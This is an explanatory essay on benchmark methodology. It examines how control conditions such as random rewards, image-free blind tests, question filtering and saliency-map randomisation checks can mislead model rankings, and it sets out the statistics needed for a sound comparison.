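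As with the maximum random baseline for prompts, a fair comparison of the best runs must allow each method the same number of attempts. The best of the first 16 runs on the original problems scored 38.0%, and running another 16 raised the best score to 78.0%. Choosing a run by its test score also reintroduces information about correct answers that the random rewards had removed.

With random tokens in the template, the model's score moved by an average of 12.6 points up or down, compared with 1.1 for random tokens alone, a highly significant difference. Large gains occurred in 4 runs with the template and 0 without it, which is not a significant difference (*p* = 0.125). The template condition made the model less stable, but there is no good evidence that it made improvement more likely.

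Mao and colleagues conclude that the template cues the model to attempt a particular kind of task, which brings out abilities it already has, and that random updates sometimes strengthen those abilities. That would explain how a model can improve without being given any real problems. They also acknowledge that the mechanism may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers.

The experiment can't isolate the template as the cause, because the two random-token conditions differ in other ways too. The condition without the template used different random strings, matched to the length of the whole prompt instead of just the question. Its tokens also excluded digits and words such as "solve" and "math", which the other condition allowed. Similarly, the unrelated questions differ from the original problems in more than topic, because they had no digits and mostly avoided quantitative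 subjects.

The test questions always appeared in the template too, so training on bare random tokens may have left the score unchanged because those prompts looked nothing like the test, rather than because they failed to bring out mathematical ability. A cleaner experiment would train on the same random strings with the mathematics template, with an unrelated template and with no template.

Part of the measured improvement may also come from changes in how the model presents its answers. The main scoring rule searches the output for a likely final answer and accepts formats other than the one requested. The run that scored 86.5% scored zero under a stricter rule that required the requested format. For a checkpoint from the end of the first training stage, ignoring any further questions the model invented after answering raised the starting score from 2.5% to 41.5%. The same change raised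 the score of a slightly later checkpoint only from 13.5% to 14.5%, so this effect can't explain every gain.

Mao and colleagues found that random rewards improved results on freshly generated problems, which suggests that memorised answers don't fully explain the effect. But familiarity with the type of problem may matter. None of the 200 random-reward runs that started from OLMo-2 checkpoints in the first stage of training ended at 50% or higher, compared with 15 of 96 from the second stage. The second stage added word problems of the same style to the training data, but it also included other changes.

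## Why a control result does not settle a ranking

Benchmarks exist largely to compare models, so researchers who use a control to find a problem often try to use the same control to rank models more fairly. One approach ranks models by the real–control gap. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) calls the difference between a model's scores with and without images "multi-modal gain" and proposes this measure partly to make comparisons between models fair. Asadi and colleagues also recommend measures of this difference over plain accuracy. Another approach removes the questions models can answer without the signal and ranks the models on the rest.

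Both approaches can rank the models incorrectly. A high blind score shows that a benchmark's text predicts many of its answers, and a large gap shows that a model scores much lower without the images, but neither shows that one model uses images better than another. In the probing studies, the ranking of ELMo's two layers reversed when Hewitt and Liang switched from accuracy to selectivity, possibly only because words were harder to identify in one layer.

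### Equal ability, different gaps

When two sources of information overlap, their gaps don't add up to the model's full score. Suppose 100 questions each come with a photograph and a caption. A model can answer 60 from the caption and 60 from the photograph, including 30 that it can answer from either, so it gets 90 right. Removing the photographs lowers its score by 30 points, and so does removing the captions. These gaps add up to only 60 because they leave out the 30 questions that the model can answer from either source.

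Suppose the model then gains some general knowledge and can answer 20 of the photograph-only questions from the caption as well. It still gets 90 right and its vision is unchanged, but removing the photographs now lowers its score by only 10 points. A ranking by gap would put the improved model below the original.

Gaps can also add up to more than the whole score. In Feng and colleagues' dataset of paired code words, hiding either word lowers accuracy from 100% to 33%, so the two gaps total about 133 points.

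The higher a model scores without pictures, the less its score can rise with them. If pictures let two models answer half of the questions they would otherwise miss, a model that scores 40% without them rises to 70%, while one that scores 80% rises to 90%. The gaps are 30 and 10 points, although the pictures helped both models at the same rate. Low scores with pictures can also make the gap smaller. *Divide, Conquer and Combine* (2024) reports a relatively low multi-modal gain on HR-Bench 8K, a test with very detailed pictures, and attributes it to the models' low accuracy with the pictures.

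Models also react differently to a missing or strange input. Suppose two models both score 70% with photographs. Without the photographs, one guesses on every question and scores 46%. The other guesses equally well but declines to answer half of the questions, so it scores 23%. Their gaps are 24 and 47 points, and the difference between the gaps comes entirely from the refusals. Refusals may account for some of Gemini-3-Pro's unusually large gaps.

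Test settings can have a similar effect. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5 with "high" reasoning effort when it had the images and "medium" when it didn't, because without images it sometimes never finished at the higher setting. They found no significant difference between the settings on the datasets they checked. But changing a setting for only one developer's models can widen or narrow the gap between scores with and without images for only those models.

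A model may also use a shortcut only when the real signal is missing. Suppose one model uses every photograph and relies on the wording only when there is no photograph. Another answers 60 of 100 questions from the wording whether or not there is a photograph, and uses the photograph only for the rest. Both could score 80% with photographs and 60% without them. An experimenter could tell them apart by substituting photographs that change the correct answers. The first model would still get about 80% right, while the second would miss most of the 60 questions it answers from the wording.

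Goyal (2026), in *The Expense of Seeing*, uses the term "ablation fallacy" for the mistake of treating a model's performance without an image as a direct measure of how well it uses one. Goyal proposes replacing the image with text containing the same relevant information. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 60% with a chart of share prices and 95% with a table of the same prices, so it can do the reasoning but has trouble reading the chart.

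The proposal works best when the picture was made from data, as a chart is. For a chest X-ray, Goyal suggests text such as "Clear lungs", which already contains an expert's reading of the image. A higher score with that text therefore wouldn't show that the model had missed information it should have found easily.

### How the B-Clean filter changed the order

B-Clean, the filter that Asadi and colleagues propose, works as follows:

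1. Test every candidate model on the whole benchmark without the images.
2. Remove each question that at least one candidate answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, and remove the questions it can answer too.
4. Test the candidates with images on the questions that remain.

They applied it, without the optional step, to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. They describe the remaining questions as ones none of the three models could answer without the image.

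Lucky guesses alone would remove many questions. If three models guess independently among four options, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − (3/4)³, or 57.8%. With five options, it is 48.8%. The last column of the table uses the models' actual blind scores and assumes that their successes are independent. The last two columns are not in the paper but can be calculated from its figures.

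| Benchmark | Questions kept | Removed | Expected from uniform guessing | Expected if blind successes were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro (4 options) | 428 of 1,730 | 75.3% | 57.8% | 85.5% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (5 options) | 514 of 2,000 | 74.3% | 48.8% | 82.3% |
| MicroVQA (5 options) | 240 of 1,042 | 77.0% | 48.8% | 79.0% |

The filter removed far more questions than it would have if the models had been guessing, so some of those questions did have informative text. But the filter doesn't separate them from questions a model answered correctly by luck. The questions that survive may also still be answerable blind. If the three models had only been guessing, 42% of the four-option questions would have survived, and a model guessing again would get a quarter of those right.

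On MicroVQA, the filter also removed many questions where the images had helped. GPT-5.1 got about 641 questions right with the images and 456 without them, so it got at least 185 right only with the images. On the filtered benchmark it got 37 right. Unless its answers changed between the two tests, the filter removed at least 148 of the questions for which GPT-5.1 had needed the images, because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly without images. For Gemini-3-Pro, the same calculation gives about 326.

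GPT-5.1's 37 correct answers are 15.4% of the 240 questions, less than the 20% expected from guessing. Luck would produce a score that low about 4% of the time, but the filter is a better explanation. It kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered incorrectly without the images. If GPT-5.1 ignored the images and repeated those answers, it would score 0%, while a model that ignored the images and guessed at random each time would score about 20%. The guessing model would rank higher on the filtered benchmark, although neither model had used the images.

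After filtering, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro changed places on two of the three benchmarks. The table also gives each model's real–blind gap, calculated from the published scores and counts.

| Benchmark and measure | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro, all questions | 81.0% | 76.0% | 68.0% |
| MMMU-Pro, filtered | 72.8% | 67.1% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, real–blind gap | 36.4 points | 28.1 points | 18.4 points |
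| MedXpertQA-MM, all questions | 77.8% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, filtered | 52.3% | 41.1% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, real–blind gap | 39.9 points | 21.7 points | 16.7 points |

Asadi and colleagues take the changes as a sign that answers found without the images had partly inflated the original rankings. But the leads in both new rankings are within sampling error. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro leads by 5 questions out of 428, or 1.2 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% interval from −5.1 to 7.4. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 leads by 10 questions out of 514, or 1.9 points, and the same calculation gives an interval from −4.0 to 7.9.

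The models answered the same questions, so a paired test would be more precise, but it still couldn't make the MMMU-Pro result significant. In the most favourable case, Gemini-2.5-Pro got every question right that GPT-5.1 did, plus five more. An exact paired test would then give *p* = 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. The lead on MedXpertQA-MM would be significant only if there were at most 20 questions, out of 514, that one model got right and the other got wrong. That is unlikely when both score around 40%.

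The original order on MMMU-Pro has much better support. GPT-5.1 leads by 8.0 points on the full benchmark, with an interval of about 5.0 to 11.0. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro originally led by only 0.4 points, well within sampling error, so the filter did not overturn an established order.

Gemini-2.5-Pro's MMMU-Pro scores are also puzzling. It scored 68.0% on all the questions and 68.2% on those left after some were removed, which implies about 68% on the removed ones. Yet the removed questions include all 858 that it had answered correctly without images, which should have been easier for it. Perhaps the two scores come from runs with different settings, which could be enough to produce a swap this small.

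Ranking the models by real–blind gap restores the original order on MMMU-Pro but gives the same order as the filter on MedXpertQA-MM. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than Gemini-2.5-Pro with the images and 5.4 points lower without them, so it has the larger gap. A model can therefore rank higher by gap because it did worse on the control.

Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that B-Clean gives relative results for the chosen models. They warn against treating the scores as absolute or comparing them with scores from models left out of the filtering. Because each model in the filtering removes questions for all the others, adding a fourth model could change the order of the first three.

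### Filtering with one model and ranking others

*Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (StepFun-Audio Team, 2026) tested models that take in sound, pictures and text. To find questions that don't require sound, the team gave each question 16 times to Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, which can't process sound, and removed the question if any answer was right. A model guessing at random each time among four options would be right at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time, so this rule can remove nearly every question if the model's answers vary.

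The table shows accuracy on two of the benchmarks before and after filtering, with the filtering model in the first row.

| Model | Daily-Omni, all | Daily-Omni, filtered | WorldSense, all | WorldSense, filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking | 54.6% | 1.8% | 40.6% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 46.9% | 27.5% | 37.2% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 51.5% | 31.8% | 40.3% | 24.3% |
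| Qwen3-Omni-30B-Instruct | 57.7% | 31.2% | 43.8% | 23.8% |

On Daily-Omni, the filtering model goes from 8 points ahead of the smallest model to 26 points behind it after filtering. It scores 1.8% on the remaining multiple-choice questions, which is far below chance, mostly because the filter kept only questions the model had already failed 16 times. The model also can't hear the recordings, so one would expect it to do poorly on questions that require them.

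Filtering also reverses the order of the other three models on WorldSense. Only 1.1 points separate them afterwards, and with 875 questions the standard error of a difference is about 2 points, so the new order is weak evidence of which model is better. The team says this comparison is meant to diagnose leaks rather than rank models.

However, the paper does make a ranking claim elsewhere, reporting that the team's own 3-billion-weight model slightly exceeds Qwen3-Omni-30B-Instruct on the cleaned collection of nine benchmarks. The team built its model from Qwen2.5-Omni, while the filtering model and Qwen3-Omni both belong to the Qwen3 generation. If related models tend to answer the same questions from the pictures alone, the filter removed more of the questions that suited Qwen3-Omni. The size of this effect is unknown, and it can't apply to the two benchmarks the team left unfiltered, which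 supply 4,931 of the 8,551 questions. Repeating the comparison with a filtering model from another developer would test for the effect.

### Ranking saliency maps with a randomisation test

Researchers had a similar dispute several years earlier about saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered to a model's prediction. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods modify the gradient to produce cleaner maps, but these aren't necessarily accurate.

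Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two controls. The first replaces the network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer and working back, and compares the saliency maps before and after. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those from a network trained on the real labels. A map that hardly changes can't explain what the network learned.

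The plain gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which is based on the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed. It discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, and its maps resembled those of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects in a picture without using a trained network.

Some results depended on how the experimenters compared the maps. Several methods multiply each pixel by its gradient. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is always zero and the digit stays visible even when the network is random. For one such method, integrated gradients, the maps looked similar before and after randomisation, but the correlation between them fell to about zero when the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction.

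Adebayo and colleagues presented the tests as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks and described the paper as a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Other researchers later scored methods by the amount of change, treating a larger change as better.

Binder, Weber and colleagues, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, explain why this score can't rank methods. A common measure of how similar two maps *A* and *B* are includes the factor

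(2σ_AB + *C*)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. Take variances of 1 and *C* = 0.01. If the maps have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 0.50. If both maps are independent random noise, it is about 0.005. A program that draws random dots and ignores the network would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

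Binder and colleagues also argue that accurate maps should stay partly the same when the later layers are randomised. The earlier layers are left intact, so features they do not respond to remain irrelevant. Strong signals from those layers also tend to dominate after randomisation. By their formula, if one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another group of equal size, the weaker group contributes more under random weights at most about 3% of the time. Many networks also have connections that skip layers and carry information past the randomised weights. A method that reflects all this accurately will produce similar maps before and after randomisation, and score lower as a result.

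Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation scores with an occlusion test, which blurs the parts of a picture that a map marks as important and measures how quickly the prediction weakens. Guided Backpropagation did poorly on the randomisation test but clearly beat several gradient methods on the occlusion test. The occlusion test is also flawed, because blurred pictures are unlike normal ones. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use randomisation only as a yes/no test of whether a map responds to the network's weights, and should combine several kinds of evidence.

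Whether a method passes can also depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a single digit contains little to highlight except the digit, so the maps for a trained network and a random one may match even if the method works. They therefore built tasks where the correct map was known. One showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the random one. This positive control shows that the method can respond to what a network has learned, but not that it does so reliably on ordinary photographs.

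Later work repaired parts of the test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) averaged each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the picture to reduce noise. The largest difference in similarity between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so by this measure the noise that averaging removes accounted for only a small part of the spread. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the predictions of Earth-system models, also compares random networks with one another. In its hurricane example, the trained network's maps were always less similar to the random networks' maps than the random networks' maps were to each other, so training had changed the maps by more than a new random seed would.

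*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses randomisation only as a check and ranks nine methods mainly by "faithfulness", a score based on adding and removing parts of the picture. The two measures rank the methods quite differently. Grad-SHAP and integrated gradients had two of the lowest faithfulness scores, 0.343 and 0.374, but their maps had almost no correlation with those from randomised networks (0.015 and 0.016). The new method, Ra-NEM, had a correlation of 0.051 and the highest average faithfulness, 0.494.

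Ra-NEM ranked first, but its training directly optimises the kind of score used for the ranking. It came first on three networks and fifth on the fourth, so its average lead, though highly significant in a paired test, doesn't make it the best choice for every network.

### What a ranking claim would need

A researcher who wants to claim that GPT-5.1 makes better use of images than Gemini-2.5-Pro needs several controls, because each one can affect the models differently. Leaving the image out may trigger refusals, while mismatched images can suggest wrong answers. Editing an image so that the correct answer changes tests more directly whether a model bases its answer on the image. The researcher should keep the prompts and reasoning settings the same in every condition and report refusals separately. If the models rank differently under different controls, the researcher has to explain why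 before choosing a ranking.

The claim also needs an error bar on the difference between the models, since separate error bars for each model's gap don't give one. For each question, let *a* and *a*′ be 1 if the first model is right with the real image and with the control, and 0 otherwise. Let *b* and *b*′ be the same for the second model. The difference in gaps is the average of

(*a* − *a*′) − (*b* − *b*′)

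and its standard error is the standard deviation of these values divided by √*n*. This keeps all four answers to each question together. Questions that share an image still need clustering.

Anyone working only from the published MMMU-Pro totals has to treat the four scores as independent. On that assumption, GPT-5.1's gap is 9.7 points larger than Gemini-2.5-Pro's, with an interval of roughly 5.2 to 14.2. The difference is statistically significant, but refusals or weaker guessing could still have caused part of it.

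A small lead is statistically significant only when it is measured on many questions. If two models' true scores were 67.1% and 68.2%, an unpaired comparison would need about 13,900 questions for a lead of that size to be significant. Pairing the models' answers by question would reduce that number, by an amount that depends on how often exactly one model is right.

A positive control, such as asking for a random number printed in the picture, should show that the test works for each model ranked. If one model can't read the number because its software shrinks the pictures too much, its small gap on the main benchmark may reflect picture size rather than the model ignoring images. Giving the models an accurate text version of each chart would show whether they can do the reasoning once they have the information.

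Finally, the ranking should use data that wasn't used to build the filter. One option is to filter with models that aren't in the ranking, preferably from several developers. Another is to use blind tests on one set of questions to learn which types are easy to guess, then rank the models on new questions that avoid those types. Removing the same number of questions at random, as Brown and colleagues did for VSI-Bench, shows how much the order changes just because the test is smaller. Asadi and colleagues recommend private or regularly updated benchmarks, because public questions end up in the training data of later models. New questions can still contain the same shortcuts, so they need their own blind test.
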